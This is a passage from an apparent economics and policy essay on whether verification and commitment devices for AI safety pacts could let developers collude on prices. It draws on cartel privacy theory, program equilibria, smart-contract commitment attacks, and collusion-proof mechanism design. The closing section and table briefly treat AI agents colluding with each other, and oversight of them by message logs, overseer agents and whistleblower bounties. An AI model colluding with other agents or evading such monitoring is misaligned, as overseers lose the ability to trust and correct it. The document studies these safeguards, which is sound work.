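Outsiders have the opposite problem of learning too little. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) published its main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information that could "accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason for secrecy if the aim is to slow a race. The redactions also kept rivals from learning from each other through METR, but they meant that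 everyone else had to trust METR's conclusion without seeing most of that evidence.

A yes-or-no answer also conceals how close a developer is to the threshold. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. If members of a pact asked only whether a developer had reached 2, they would get the same "no" for 1.97 as for 1.1, although only the first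 calls for preparations.

### What a cartel needs to know

Whether narrow verification hinders a cartel depends mainly on which term of the agreement is verified. If two firms that make solvents learn that each has kept its waste dumping below a limit, they usually learn little about each other's prices or sales. But if waste rises in step with production and neither firm can clean it up, a limit on waste is also a limit on output, and verifying that a rival has complied confirms that it is producing less.

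For AI developers, a limit on training or release is much closer to this exception. "Kept" means a rival is holding back a product or the work that leads to one. In the repeated game between A and B, each holds back until the other presses on. To follow that strategy, A needs to know only whether B pressed on in the last round, so a system that hides B's costs, designs and customer list still gives A enough information to enforce a cartel.

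Cartels have used auditors too. In one of the best-known price-fixing cases, the Swiss consulting firm AC-Treuhand audited sales figures for the producers of lysine, an animal-feed additive.

Members of a cartel may prefer to know less about each other. Economists have generally assumed that openness helps cartels, because it lets members catch cheats more easily. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, tried to explain why some real cartels went to great trouble to keep members' information private from each other. At Italian meetings of the graphite cartel, members passed round a calculator and each secretly added its own sales, so that everyone saw only the total. Producers of copper plumbing tubes shared a spreadsheet of each firm's deliveries until 1998, when, as their cooperation intensified, they switched to a statistical bureau that gave them only combined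 figures. They were breaking the law either way, so a wish to comply with it doesn't explain the change.

Sugaya and Wolitzky find that better information helps cartel members detect cheating and adjust their prices to the market, but also helps a member who wants to cheat choose when and how to do it. This last effect can outweigh the other two when members have promised to stay out of each other's home markets.

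Suppose B charges €10 per unit in its home market when demand is strong and €6 when it is weak, and the two are equally likely. Customers buy 100 units either way. A could supply them for €4 a unit, but has to undercut B to win the sale. If A can't tell how strong demand is, its best price is just under €10, which wins the sale half the time and earns about €300 on average. Charging just under €6 would win every time but earn only about €200. If A can see from B's recent sales that demand is strong, charging just under €10 earns about €600. Now suppose B's retaliation would cost A €450. A then enters B's market only when it can see that demand is strong, so hiding B's sales from A holds the cartel together.

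The paper's main theorem generalises this. In the notation of the repeated game, the smallest value of *d* that sustains the cartel never falls as members' information improves. The paper acknowledges that the theorem's conditions are restrictive. Members must notice at once when a rival enters their home market, be able to set their own prices without information about other markets, and know each other's costs. The statistical evidence is also weak. Three of the four cartels that relied heavily on combined figures divided the market in this way, compared with 10 of 20 others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

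A Japanese case supports the same logic. The working paper *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2026) studies a group of firms in the town of Kumatori that took turns winning auctions. When the group feared a defection, the designated winner kept its bid secret from the designated losers, who then couldn't be sure of undercutting it.

An intermediary can deliberately help firms collude by limiting what it tells them. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) models an algorithm that observes demand or costs and tells competing firms only what will maximise their joint profit. Its best policy is to hide the exact state of the market above some cutoff. An evaluator that gives rivals only limited answers can therefore still help them collude.

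Despite these results, secrecy can still help prevent collusion. In other work, Sugaya and Wolitzky found that full openness is best for a cartel in some standard models where rivals sell similar but not identical products to the same customers. Those models probably describe chatbot subscriptions better than the graphite model does. If so, hiding prices and sales from rivals would make price-fixing harder. It would protect trade secrets either way. The theory is more useful as a warning to courts. Wolitzky told MIT News that firms accused of collusion often point out that they shared little information. Members of a narrowly verified pact could truthfully say the same.

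### Choosing what to verify

Members can word a term so that a verdict of "kept" reveals less about how they are competing. Suppose one pact forbids its members to train any model above a certain size before 2028, while another forbids it only until the previous model has passed a danger test. Under the first, A learns from "kept" that B is holding back. Under the second, B may be holding back, or it may have passed the test and be training at full speed. A zero-knowledge proof can in principle establish that one of these is true without revealing which. A would then know that B was not skipping the danger test, but could not rely on B to hold back.

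The second term also does less to end a race, because A might still hurry for fear that B will pass the test first. If the danger comes from the speed of the whole field rather than untested models, members may need the first term, and then their answers would verify the same restraint that a cartel would want to confirm.

A cartel could abuse the second term too, by choosing a test that no model can pass. The pact would then work like a ban on training, and verification would find no violations because every member would be keeping its promise. Baker and colleagues argue more generally that proving a model meets a technical rule doesn't show that the rule addresses the danger. Someone who understands the danger and doesn't profit from the restriction has to judge the test itself.

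## Can a commitment device enforce safety terms but not market terms?

A commitment device can enforce a safety term without reading or setting prices, but its users may still be able to fix prices. If they value the safety pact and can end it at will, the threat of ending it can deter them from undercutting a fixed price. Restricting the device to safety terms therefore does little to prevent collusion unless the members' power to end the pact is also restricted.

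A commitment device might be a deposit that a developer forfeits for skipping a safety test, or a chip that refuses to run computations above a certain size. Developers in a race need these devices more than cartel members do, because a race may end too soon for repeated dealing to make rivals keep their agreements.

### A program that reads its rival

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed that rivals can cooperate even in a single round if each can read the other's instructions. Each player writes a program, and a computer runs both to decide what the players do. Each program can also read the other's text and compare it with its own.

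Suppose A and B, the rivals in the earlier payoff table, both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, press on." The texts match, so both hold back and earn 6. If A submits a different program, the texts no longer match and B's program presses on, which leaves A with 4 at most. Neither rival can gain by changing only its own program, and Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. It requires no patience and no court, and it works even if both rivals know there will be no second round.

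The device works only if each side can read the other's program and the programs actually control what the players do. A company could publish a cooperative program and then tell its staff to ignore it. The texts also have to match exactly, so one extra space in A's program would make both sides press on. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* calls these equilibria "very brittle". It studies programs that run each other instead of comparing texts, so a difference in wording doesn't matter if the behaviour is the same.

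### Almost any bargain will do

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) shows that the same mechanism can support practically every bargain the players might accept, not just mutual restraint.

The theorem starts from what each player can guarantee itself. Write *u*ᵢ for the payoff of player *i*, and *v*ᵢ for the most that player *i* can secure when the other player does its worst:

*v*ᵢ = min (over the other player's strategies) of max (over player *i*'s strategies) of *u*ᵢ

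In the table for A and B, *v*ᵢ is 4 for both, because a rival's worst move is to press on and the best reply to that earns 4. Now let γ be a plan that gives each row of the table some probability. For any two-player game with finitely many moves, there is one set of devices that can support every plan γ for which

*u*₁(γ) ≥ *v*₁ and *u*₂(γ) ≥ *v*₂.

"Support" means that the players can choose devices that yield those payoffs on average, and neither can gain by choosing differently. The devices are voluntary, so either player can ignore them and play the original game.

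The proof describes how such a device could work. Each player submits a plan, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. If both submit the same plan, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw a row from the plan. Neither player can bias the draw, because the other's number is random. If the plans differ, each player makes its fallback move, which is chosen to hold the other down to *v*ᵢ, so neither player gains by submitting a different plan.

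This theorem does not include outsiders, so a device that can get A and B to hold back from a dangerous release can just as well get them to hold back from cutting prices. The result extends to more than two players if those who punish a defector can coordinate their moves.

Even a device that looks good for customers can support a cartel. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a shop that advertises a price of $500 and promises to match any competitor's price. If every shop makes this promise, a shop that cuts its price wins no customers, because the others' prices fall at once. In some standard models, each shop then does best by charging the monopoly price whatever the others do.

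### The advantage of committing first

The folk theorem establishes which bargains commitment devices can support, but not which one the players will reach. That may depend on who commits first. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) studies smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a shared public ledger called a blockchain. A player can use a smart contract to make a threat credible by committing to carry it out even when that would be irrational. Being able to deploy a contract first is never a disadvantage, since a player with nothing to gain can deploy an empty one.

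Suppose A can deploy a contract before B does anything. The contract commits A to press on unless B commits to hold back. If B commits, A still presses on with a probability of just under 40% and otherwise holds back. B earns slightly more than 4 by accepting and at most 4 by refusing, so it accepts. A earns almost 6.8, compared with 6 if both had held back. In the safety version, outsiders suffer an expected loss of about 2.4, which a fairer pact would have prevented.

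The first mover can also organise its rivals against someone else. *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes an auction with three bidders and two identical items. If the bidders value an item at $6, $8 and $10 and know each other's values, the top two normally each bid just over $6, and the seller collects about $12.

Now the $10 bidder deploys a contract. If the other two commit to bidding the smallest possible amount, it will bid twice that amount. Otherwise it will bid just over $6 as usual. The others do better by complying, because each then has an even chance of getting the second item almost free. That chance is worth $3 to the $6 bidder, who would otherwise have got nothing, and $4 to the $8 bidder, who would otherwise have gained $2. The seller gets almost nothing. With three bidders, this attack fails if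 the middle bidder values the item at more than about twice what the lowest bidder does.

A later paper, *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024), shows how the first mover can take everything. In its example, vendors sell popsicles along a one-way boardwalk. A popsicle is worth $1 to the buyer, and suppose the buyer loses a tenth of that benefit by walking on to the next stall. Competition then limits the first vendor to charging about 10 cents. But that vendor can deploy a contract that gives popsicles away if any rival commits to a price below $1. The rivals can't win a sale by undercutting, so they have no reason to try, and the first vendor can charge the whole dollar. Landis and Schwartzbach did not think anyone could carry out this attack on the blockchains of 2024, partly because most supported too few kinds of instruction.

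A commitment device for safety terms should therefore take effect only when every member has signed the same text, as an ordinary contract does. Members may still bargain hard over the text, but none of them can use the device to commit to a threat before the others have signed.

### Restricting the device

Kalai and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be better to build a smaller set of devices that supports only some outcomes, such as fair ones. Fairness between members would not protect outsiders. Purpose limitation applies the same idea to protect them, by restricting what a device reads, what it can do, or who may write its terms.

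Suppose each developer decides whether to run a danger test and what to charge subscribers. A commitment device detects only whether the test took place, and its only penalty is to confiscate a deposit. The price doesn't affect the deposit, so if the developers interact only once, each charges what it would have charged without the device. Purpose limitation therefore works completely in this simple setting.

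The deposit could be held in escrow, perhaps by the kind of AI arbitrator that Forethought proposes. For A and B, 4 units each would be enough, since the fine only has to exceed 3. A developer would get its deposit back only after an evaluator confirmed that the developer had run the agreed test before releasing its model. Forfeited deposits should go to the public, because members who received them would profit from each other's failures. Escrow needs no new hardware, but a deposit large enough to deter a leading developer could keep a small entrant out.

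A chip could enforce a limit more directly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that could check and restrict the chip's work. The rules could cap the total computing used to train a model or allow a model to run only with particular safeguards. If incumbents chose those safeguards, the second rule could keep a competitor's product off the market. This flexibility makes the chip useful for many safety agreements, but the hardware doesn't restrict what the rules are used for. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could hold the power to write them.

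Scher and Thiergart describe narrower and broader versions of this idea. Firmware, the basic software built into a chip, could block any training run spread over more than, say, 16 chips. Alternatively, a verifier could approve every job in advance, and the chip would not work without a valid signature. The broader version can enforce subtler safety rules, but the verifier may need substantial access to the developer's algorithms and would have a say in everything the developer does.

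| Device | What it reads | What it can do | How a cartel could misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | Whether a test took place | Keep a deposit | Set a deposit that entrants can't afford |
| Ceiling on training | Computing used in a run | Stop the run | Set the ceiling low enough to delay better products |
| Approval of each job | The job, perhaps with its algorithms | Refuse the job | Refuse work on a competing product |
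| Renewable licence | Whether a valid licence has arrived | Disable the chip | Withhold the licence from a member that cuts prices |

Even the form of a computing ceiling affects the market. As *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains, an agreement can express a computing threshold as a total number of operations or as operations per second. A ceiling on the operations in one training run lets a developer serve any number of customers with the finished model. A ceiling on the combined speed of all its chips would limit sales too.

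Members could also use the device's inputs to make its outcome depend on prices. Suppose an escrow checks only for B's signature on A's safety test. B can look at A's prices before deciding whether to sign. The trigger should therefore depend on a fixed measurement or an independent evaluator, never on a rival's consent, even though both options bring the difficulties of checking compliance.

Most of the chip-based devices are not ready yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical, and notes that new chips take years to design and longer to replace the old ones. Cloud companies can already cut off customers who break a rule, but those customers can move to a provider in another country or buy their own chips.

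### How a safety pact can prop up a cartel

Purpose limitation worked in the single-round example because rivals had no later round in which to respond to a price cut. When rivals meet repeatedly, they can punish a price cut by ending their cooperation on safety.

A similar problem arises when firms compete in several markets at once, such as airlines that share many routes. *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) identifies conditions under which this contact makes collusion easier, because a firm that cheats in one market can face retaliation in all of them.

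Contact across markets is not enough on its own to support collusion, though. If the firms and markets are all identical, a firm that cheats will do so in every market, because it expects retaliation in all of them anyway. With two markets, its immediate gain and its later loss both double, so linking the markets does not change its incentive to cheat. Lecture notes by the economist Lars Sørgard set out this "irrelevance result". For the link to support collusion in one market, firms need another market where the loss from retaliation is larger than the gain from cheating.

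A safety pact can supply that. Suppose price collusion pays each firm 10 a period. A firm that undercuts the others earns 18 once and then 5 in every later period, because the collusion collapses. Let *d*, the value today of one unit in the next period, be 0.4, a low figure that might suit firms that expect the contest to end soon.

A firm that cheats gains 18 − 10 = 8 immediately, then loses 5 in every later period. The present value of those losses is 5 × *d*/(1 − *d*), or about 3.3. This is less than the gain, so every firm would rather cheat and the collusion fails.

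Adding a safety pact worth 8 a period to each firm can sustain the collusion, even if a device enforces the pact perfectly and never touches prices. The other members can still let the pact lapse. If they do so after a price cut, the firm that cut its price loses 13 a period instead of 5. The threat is now worth 13 × 0.4/0.6, or about 8.7, which is more than the gain of 8 from cheating. Any pact worth more than 7 a period would have the same effect.

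| What the firms have at stake | Gain from cheating | Later loss per period | Value of that loss today | Does collusion hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in one market | 8 | 5 | 3.3 | No |
| Prices in two identical markets | 16 | 10 | 6.7 | No |
| Prices, and a pact that nobody can break | 8 | 13 | 8.7 | Yes |
| Prices, and a pact that a cheat can break for a gain of 2 | 10 | 13 | 8.7 | No |

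The last row shows that good enforcement can make the problem worse. Without the device, a firm that is about to lose the pact anyway has no reason not to break it too, and the extra 2 it gains makes cheating worthwhile. The device removes that extra gain, so members can enforce prices by threatening each other with the loss of the pact's full value.

The example assumes that the other firms notice a price cut before the next period and retaliate forever, that the pact is worth the same in every period whatever happens to prices, and that a firm can't get the pact's benefits elsewhere. It also assumes that members would let the pact lapse after a price cut. This is the most doubtful assumption, because each of them would lose 8 a period too, so they might all prefer to complain but keep the pact.

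With three or more members, the others could instead expel the cheat and keep the pact for themselves, which seems a more believable threat. An experiment with buyer groups, in which competitors purchase supplies together at a lower cost, supports this. In *Do buyer groups facilitate collusion?* (Normann, Rösch and Schultz, 2014), students ran firms in three-firm markets. The groups reduced output only when they could exclude single firms, although in theory the threat to dissolve the whole group should also have helped them do so. But a developer expelled from a safety pact might start racing again and endanger the remaining members, so expulsion is riskier here than in a buyer group. Members could more easily withhold side benefits such as shared test results.

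### Does cooperation really spill over?

Evidence from airlines suggests that meeting in many markets sometimes helps firms collude. *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* found that carriers that met in few markets did not cooperate on fares, while those that met in many coordinated almost perfectly. It also found that extra contact made a difference only when contact was low or moderate.

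*Spillovers from legal cooperation to non-competitive prices* (Hinloopen, Martin and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment on binding agreements. Pairs of participants set prices in one market and then in a second, unrelated one. Some pairs could make a binding price agreement in the first market, but none could discuss the second. Everyone switched partners after each round. The agreements raised the share of non-competitive prices in the second market from 40% to 63%. The rise disappeared when the agreements were not binding or when participants faced a different rival in the second market.

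These participants had little opportunity to retaliate later, so the linkage example can't easily explain the result. Hinloopen and colleagues attribute it to reciprocity, in which people who had just cooperated with a rival were reluctant to undercut that rival. The effect was strong only among participants who showed some concern for others' earnings, and it did not appear overall in markets with three firms or when the same pair met repeatedly. It is therefore weaker evidence about AI developers, because there are more than two of them and they deal with each other for years. The binding agreements also concerned prices, and a promise to run safety tests may not create the same goodwill.

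Joint research is a closer parallel to safety cooperation. Hinloopen and colleagues cite studies that found lawful research ventures spilled over into collusion over products, and an experiment in which binding research agreements brought prices closer to the cartel level. Together, these findings are enough to make linkage a real concern, but we can't estimate from them how often a safety pact would lead to collusion.

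### Who controls the exit

If members can't end the pact in response to a price cut, the threat in the example falls back to 3.3 and the collusion fails. One way to stop them is to require a public body's consent before they end the pact or expel anyone. With *d* at 0.4, the expected loss is too small to deter a price cut if the public body would refuse more than one request in eight.

Delaying exit also weakens the threat. If members have to give one period's notice before leaving, the cheat keeps the pact's benefits for one more period, and the threat falls from 8.7 to about 5.5. An agreement that expires unless renewed has the opposite effect, because members can let it lapse at each renewal date.

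Both remedies work less well against patient firms. With *d* at 0.6, the threat of lower prices alone is worth 7.5, so the firms need only another 0.5 from the pact to reach 8. It would take seven periods' notice to stop the collusion, and a public body would have to refuse about 96% of requests. When firms are already close to sustaining a cartel, almost any valuable cooperation between them could be enough to sustain it, and competition authorities would have to monitor prices directly.

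Chips could be designed to slow a state's exit from an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that rules built into chips would bind member states until they agreed on new ones. A state able to make its own chips could still leave by gradually producing unrestricted ones, but the others would have time to react. However, if a quorum can write new rules, it may also be able to disable one member's chips overnight, and could use that threat in a trade dispute. New rules should therefore apply to all members alike.

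If a pact is hard to end, members may be stuck with terms that turn out to be useless or harmful, and developers may refuse to join. Banning every link between safety and business would also remove a way to enforce safety terms, because a link can strengthen either kind of agreement. If a safety pact is too weak to survive alone, a profitable joint venture could strengthen it by excluding anyone who skips a danger test. It would make sense to allow commercial penalties for breaking a safety term but no safety penalties for cutting a price. Someone independent would then have to confirm the safety breach, or members could invent one whenever a rival's prices fell too low.

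## What does mechanism design say about collusion-proof rules?

Well-chosen rules can make collusion pointless, sometimes without leaving the people who write them worse off. This finding comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how rules can lead self-interested people to reveal what they know. But such rules protect the people who write them, and the members of a pact usually write its rules themselves.

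In mechanism design, a *principal*, such as a buyer or a regulator, sets the rules, and *agents*, who know things the principal doesn't, respond to them. In one kind of sealed auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders have no reason to understate what the item is worth to them, because their bid affects whether they win but not what they pay.

Two bidders who trust each other can undermine an auction if one bids high, the other bids almost nothing, and they share the savings. Economists long designed rules as if this didn't happen. Their central tool, the revelation principle, states that whatever a principal can achieve with any set of rules, it can also achieve with rules under which every agent reports the truth. Martimort and Laffont (1997) point out in *Collusion Under Asymmetric Information* that this principle assumes each agent acts alone,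 and they ask what a principal can achieve when agents can also talk to each other and make side deals.

### Deals that hold without a contract

Suppose three developers have each skipped a safety test that the law requires, and each holds proof against the other two. A regulator questions them separately. If all three conceal what they did, each keeps the 3 units it saved. If anyone confesses, all three give back their savings, and those who concealed also pay a fine of 4. The regulator can also offer a reward of 5 to a developer that is the only one to confess.

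| What the developers do | Payoffs with no reward | Payoffs with the reward |
|---|---|---|
| All conceal | 3 each | 3 each |
| One confesses | 0 for the confessor, −4 for each of the others | 5 for the confessor, −4 for each of the others |
| Two confess | 0 for each confessor, −4 for the other | 0 for each confessor, −4 for the other |
| All confess | 0 each | 0 each |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of moves from which no player can gain by changing its own move alone. Without the reward, this game has two, one where all developers confess and one where all conceal. A developer that switched to concealing in the first would pay the fine, and one that switched to confessing in the second would give up 3 and get nothing in return.

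The regulator can't rely on the honest outcome, though, because the three developers could agree beforehand to conceal, and none of them would then want to back out. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, studied situations like this, where players can talk freely but can't make binding agreements. They call an equilibrium coalition-proof if no group can agree on a change that benefits all its members and that they would then stick to. Without the reward, "all confess" fails this test.

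With the reward, it passes. The three developers would still prefer to conceal together, but each would then gain 2 by confessing alone, so their agreement would not hold.

Robert Aumann proposed a stricter test in 1959. In a *strong* equilibrium, no group can gain by changing its moves together, even if its members would then abandon the new moves. "All confess" fails this test even with the reward, because all three prefer 3 to 0. Since it is the only Nash equilibrium, the game has no strong equilibrium. Moreno and Wooders (1996) consider Aumann's test too demanding, because an agreement can fail it over deviations that would themselves collapse.

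Strong equilibria are rare partly because they have to hold against every possible group of players. Three players can form 7 groups, counting individuals, and ten players can form 1,023. The largest group contains everyone, so a strong equilibrium must leave the players no way to all do better together. Games like the prisoner's dilemma therefore have none. Dividing money by majority vote has none either, because however three players split 12 units, two of them can vote to take whatever the third has. Some games also have no coalition-proof equilibrium.

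Pressing on is coalition-proof in the race between A and B, since each would break a promise to hold back. Talking alone therefore can't end a one-round race. Ending it would take a commitment device, but a device that can bind A and B to hold back can also bind the three developers to conceal. Once the developers can bind themselves, the regulator needs rules that pass something closer to Aumann's test.

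A larger reward would not help. Concealing earns the three developers 9 in total. If the reward exceeded 17, they would do better by having one developer confess, use the reward to pay the other two's fines (8 in total), and share the rest. Either way, they would profit from skipping the test. The reward in this example should be above 3, to tempt a developer to confess, but below 8, so that the group can't profit from staging a confession. Even then, it works only against developers that can't make binding agreements with each other.

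A "coalition-proof" agreement is stable for the players but not necessarily desirable, since a cartel can also be stable. Without the reward, concealing is coalition-proof and even strong. The applications in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1987) include oligopolists and incumbents that try to deter entry. A *collusion-proof* mechanism is nearly the reverse, because it leaves the players no profitable secret agreement to stabilise.

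### Outbidding the bribe

A regulator rarely sees a developer's work directly, so it relies on auditors, whom the developer may bribe. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) provides the standard model of this problem.

The model has a principal, an agent who does the work, and a supervisor who watches the agent. Output depends on the agent's effort and on whether conditions are good or bad, which the principal can't see. In good conditions the agent can work less, produce a modest amount and blame bad conditions. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the conditions, which it can hide but can't forge.

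The supervisor and the agent are tempted to collude only when conditions were good and the supervisor has proof of it. The agent will then pay the supervisor to report that it found nothing. If conditions were bad, the agent wants any proof to come out, and if the supervisor found nothing, it has no proof to withhold. The principal can prevent collusion by paying the supervisor at least as much for revealing the proof as it could get for hiding it.

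Suppose a laboratory gains 100 by hiding an unsafe training run. It would pay up to 100 for the auditor's silence. But it has to disguise the bribe, perhaps as a consulting contract or a job offer, and the disguise reduces the bribe's value by 30%. The auditor would receive at most 70, so the principal has to pay the auditor at least 70 for reporting the run. In general, if hiding the evidence is worth *G* and a bribe loses a share *k* of its value, the reward must be at least (1 − *k*)*G*.

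Tougher penalties make silence more valuable to the laboratory. If the regulator also fines the laboratory 50 for an unsafe run, the laboratory gains 150 by hiding the run, and the reward has to rise to 105. But the fine pays for part of the reward, so the regulator's net cost falls from 70 to 55. A fine of about 233 would cover the whole reward.

A second auditor also helps, if both see the same evidence and the reward goes to whoever reports it first. The laboratory would have to bribe both auditors from the same 100, so each could receive at most 35 after losses. A reward of just over 35 would then be enough, unless the auditors collude with each other.

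AI-enabled coordination could make bribery more efficient. If software could negotiate a secret side deal, hold the money in escrow and release it only after the auditor had kept quiet, a bribe might lose 5% of its value instead of 30%. The reward needed for a single auditor would then rise from 70 to 95.

The laboratory could also pay the auditor not to look. In *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) added this possibility and a cost of supervision to Tirole's model. They found that the principal can ignore this type of collusion if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost.

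An example shows why that condition matters. Suppose one audit in ten would reveal an unsafe run, and the laboratory and the auditor make their deal before either knows what this audit would show. The laboratory would pay up to 10, of which the auditor would receive 7. A reward of 70 is also worth 7 on average, but the auditor must spend 2 to do the audit, so the auditor takes the bribe. To match the bribe, the reward has to rise to 90. If half of all audits would reveal an unsafe run, a reward of 74 would be enough.

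Tirole's supervisor can't invent evidence, but a safety evaluator often has to make judgments, such as how dangerous a model is. A large reward for bad news would tempt the evaluator to exaggerate, or to demand money for not exaggerating. Rewards are better suited to facts that someone else can check, such as an undeclared training run.

### Making the group bear its own losses

Agents can also collude with each other without involving a supervisor. Whether this harms the principal depends mainly on what the agents know about each other and when they start colluding.

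This example is adapted from *Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006). A buyer badly needs a part that either of two suppliers can make. Each supplier's cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to $3 million, and only that supplier knows it. The buyer holds an auction in which the lower bidder wins and is paid the amount of the higher bid. If the suppliers don't collude, they bid their true costs, and the buyer pays $2 million on average. If they collude, they agree privately on a winner and the other bids $3 million, which is what the buyer then pays.

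Now suppose the buyer instead pays a fixed $2 million to the *higher* bidder, who has to pay the lower bidder its bid to make the part. Suppliers with costs of $0.9 million and $1.8 million would bid $1.8 million and $2.1 million. The cheaper supplier makes the part at a profit of $0.9 million, and the other keeps $0.2 million. The buyer pays $2 million whatever bids the suppliers agree on, so they can raise their combined profit only by giving the work to the cheaper one, which honest competition under these rules already does.

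Che and Kim call this "selling the firm" to the agents. The principal takes a fixed amount, and the group keeps or loses everything else. They proved that this arrangement can protect any payoff the principal could have achieved without collusion, if the agents' secrets are unrelated and the agents care only about average payoffs. The principal doesn't need to know who organises the collusion or how the members divide the gains. Under some further conditions, it can also protect its payoff against a ring within a larger group after identifying only two of the ring's members.

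The agents as a group may still prefer a different outcome from the one the principal wants, but they can't afford to bring it about. Suppose the principal's plan creates a total value of 10, and the agents must receive 4 before they will reveal what they know, so the principal keeps 6. Another plan would create 12, but the agents would have to receive 7, which would leave the principal only 5. If the agents secretly switch to that plan, they still owe the principal 6, which leaves them with 6. They need 7, because they don't know each other's secrets either and so face the same difficulty as the principal.

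However, the suppliers risk losing money. If their costs are $2.4 million and $2.7 million, they bid $2.3 million and $2.4 million, and both take a loss. A supplier that was afraid of losses, or that could withdraw after seeing the bids, would disrupt the arrangement.

The principal may also have to treat agents differently from one another. Laffont and Martimort (1995), in *Collusion and Delegation*, found that collusion can do harm when limits on communication force the principal to offer anonymous contracts, whose terms can't depend on who the agent is. Treating members differently is awkward for a safety pact, where equal terms protect a weaker member from stronger ones.

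### When rivals know similar things

AI developers' private information is probably correlated. If one developer's experiments show that a training technique is dangerous, another's probably do too, so a regulator could learn a lot by comparing their reports.

Suppose each developer has its own finding about whether the technique is dangerous, and these findings agree 90% of the time. The regulator pays each developer 1 if their reports match and fines each 9 if they don't. If all the developers report honestly, each breaks even on average, and the regulator pays nothing on average. A developer that lies alone loses 8 on average, so it has no reason to do so even if falsely reporting "safe" would earn it 5.

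But the two developers can agree to report "safe" whatever they find. Their reports then always match, so each earns 5 from the lie and 1 from the regulator. The problem gets worse if their findings agree only 60% of the time. The regulator then needs a larger payment and fine to deter a lone liar, such as 12 and 18, so each colluder receives 12 from the regulator instead of 1.

Laffont and Martimort (1998), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, analysed a more general version. Two agents privately know how much they value a public project, and their values tend to be similar. An organiser proposes coordinated lies and side payments that add up to zero. Without collusion, the principal can achieve the ideal outcome even if the agents' values are only slightly related. With collusion, the principal has to leave some agents a profit and build less than the ideal amount. If the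 values are unrelated, collusion again does not reduce the principal's payoff. Che and Kim found that with more than two agents, the principal can usually avoid the loss from collusion even when values are related.

When the two agents' values are almost always the same, the principal can also cancel the project whenever their reports differ. Little is lost, since honest reports seldom differ, and the rule breaks up the collusion because the agents don't know each other's values for certain. But Laffont and Martimort show that the advantage largely disappears if the colluders can prove to each other what they know. The best contract then ignores some of the differences between their reports.

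This is another reason to be careful with verification tools. A system that lets developers prove facts to each other in confidence would make honest cooperation easier, but it would also make some collusion easier, because developers would no longer be ignorant of each other's secrets. Losing that ignorance would matter less when the secrets are only weakly related, because Laffont and Martimort found that the colluders' ignorance gave the principal no advantage in that case.

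### Refusing to take part

These results also assume that each agent decides for itself whether to take part, before any collusion starts. If the two suppliers could agree that one would stay away, the buyer would have no second bid and might have to pay $3 million to the remaining supplier.

*Optimal collusion-proof auctions* (Che and Kim, 2009) studies bidders who collude over whether to take part as well as over their bids. The seller can do as well as without collusion if at least one bidder stays out of the colluding ring, or if there are several separate rings. If every bidder belongs to a single ring, the seller may sometimes have to refuse to sell to any of them. The threat to withhold the item has to be credible, which is hard for a government that relies on the same few AI developers.

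A voluntary scheme is especially exposed to this kind of collusion. The companies that signed the White House Accord could all threaten to leave if the auditing became too strict. A statute would stop them from leaving, unless they could move their work abroad.

### Charging the group for the harm

Selling the firm suggests a way to separate race-ending agreements from cartels without banning either. Suppose the state charged A and B, as a group, for whatever outsiders lose. In the safety version of their payoff table, outsiders lose 10 if both press on, so the group would get −2 (8 minus 10) from pressing on and 12 from holding back. In the price version, outsiders lose 10 if both hold back, so the group would get 8 from pressing on and only 2 (12 minus 10) from holding back.

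The two firms would hold back in the safety case and compete in the price case, even if they colluded perfectly. A court would not have to establish whether they had agreed, or why.

Like liability, such a charge works less well when the harm exceeds what developers could pay. The state also has to estimate the harm in advance, and if it overestimates, the charge will push developers to hold back when outsiders would rather they competed. The buyer in Che and Kim's example has a much easier task, since it knows what the part is worth and pays the same amount whatever happens.

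### Sorting good cooperation from bad

A regulator that can't set such a charge must rely on more ordinary measures. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, sort these into five kinds and propose a version of each for AI agents. The proposals are conceptual, though the paper cites some simulations. The last column of the table applies them to a race-ending agreement.

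| Mechanism | Use among firms | Version for AI agents | Effect on a race-ending agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, prison, bans from public contracts | Lower rewards in training, loss of tools, exclusion from a platform | Can enforce it or punish it |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first cartel member to confess | Immunity or bounties for agents that report others | Can expose members that cheat |
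| Monitoring and auditing | Statistical searches for suspicious bids | Message logs, overseer agents, random audits | Helps members trust each other |
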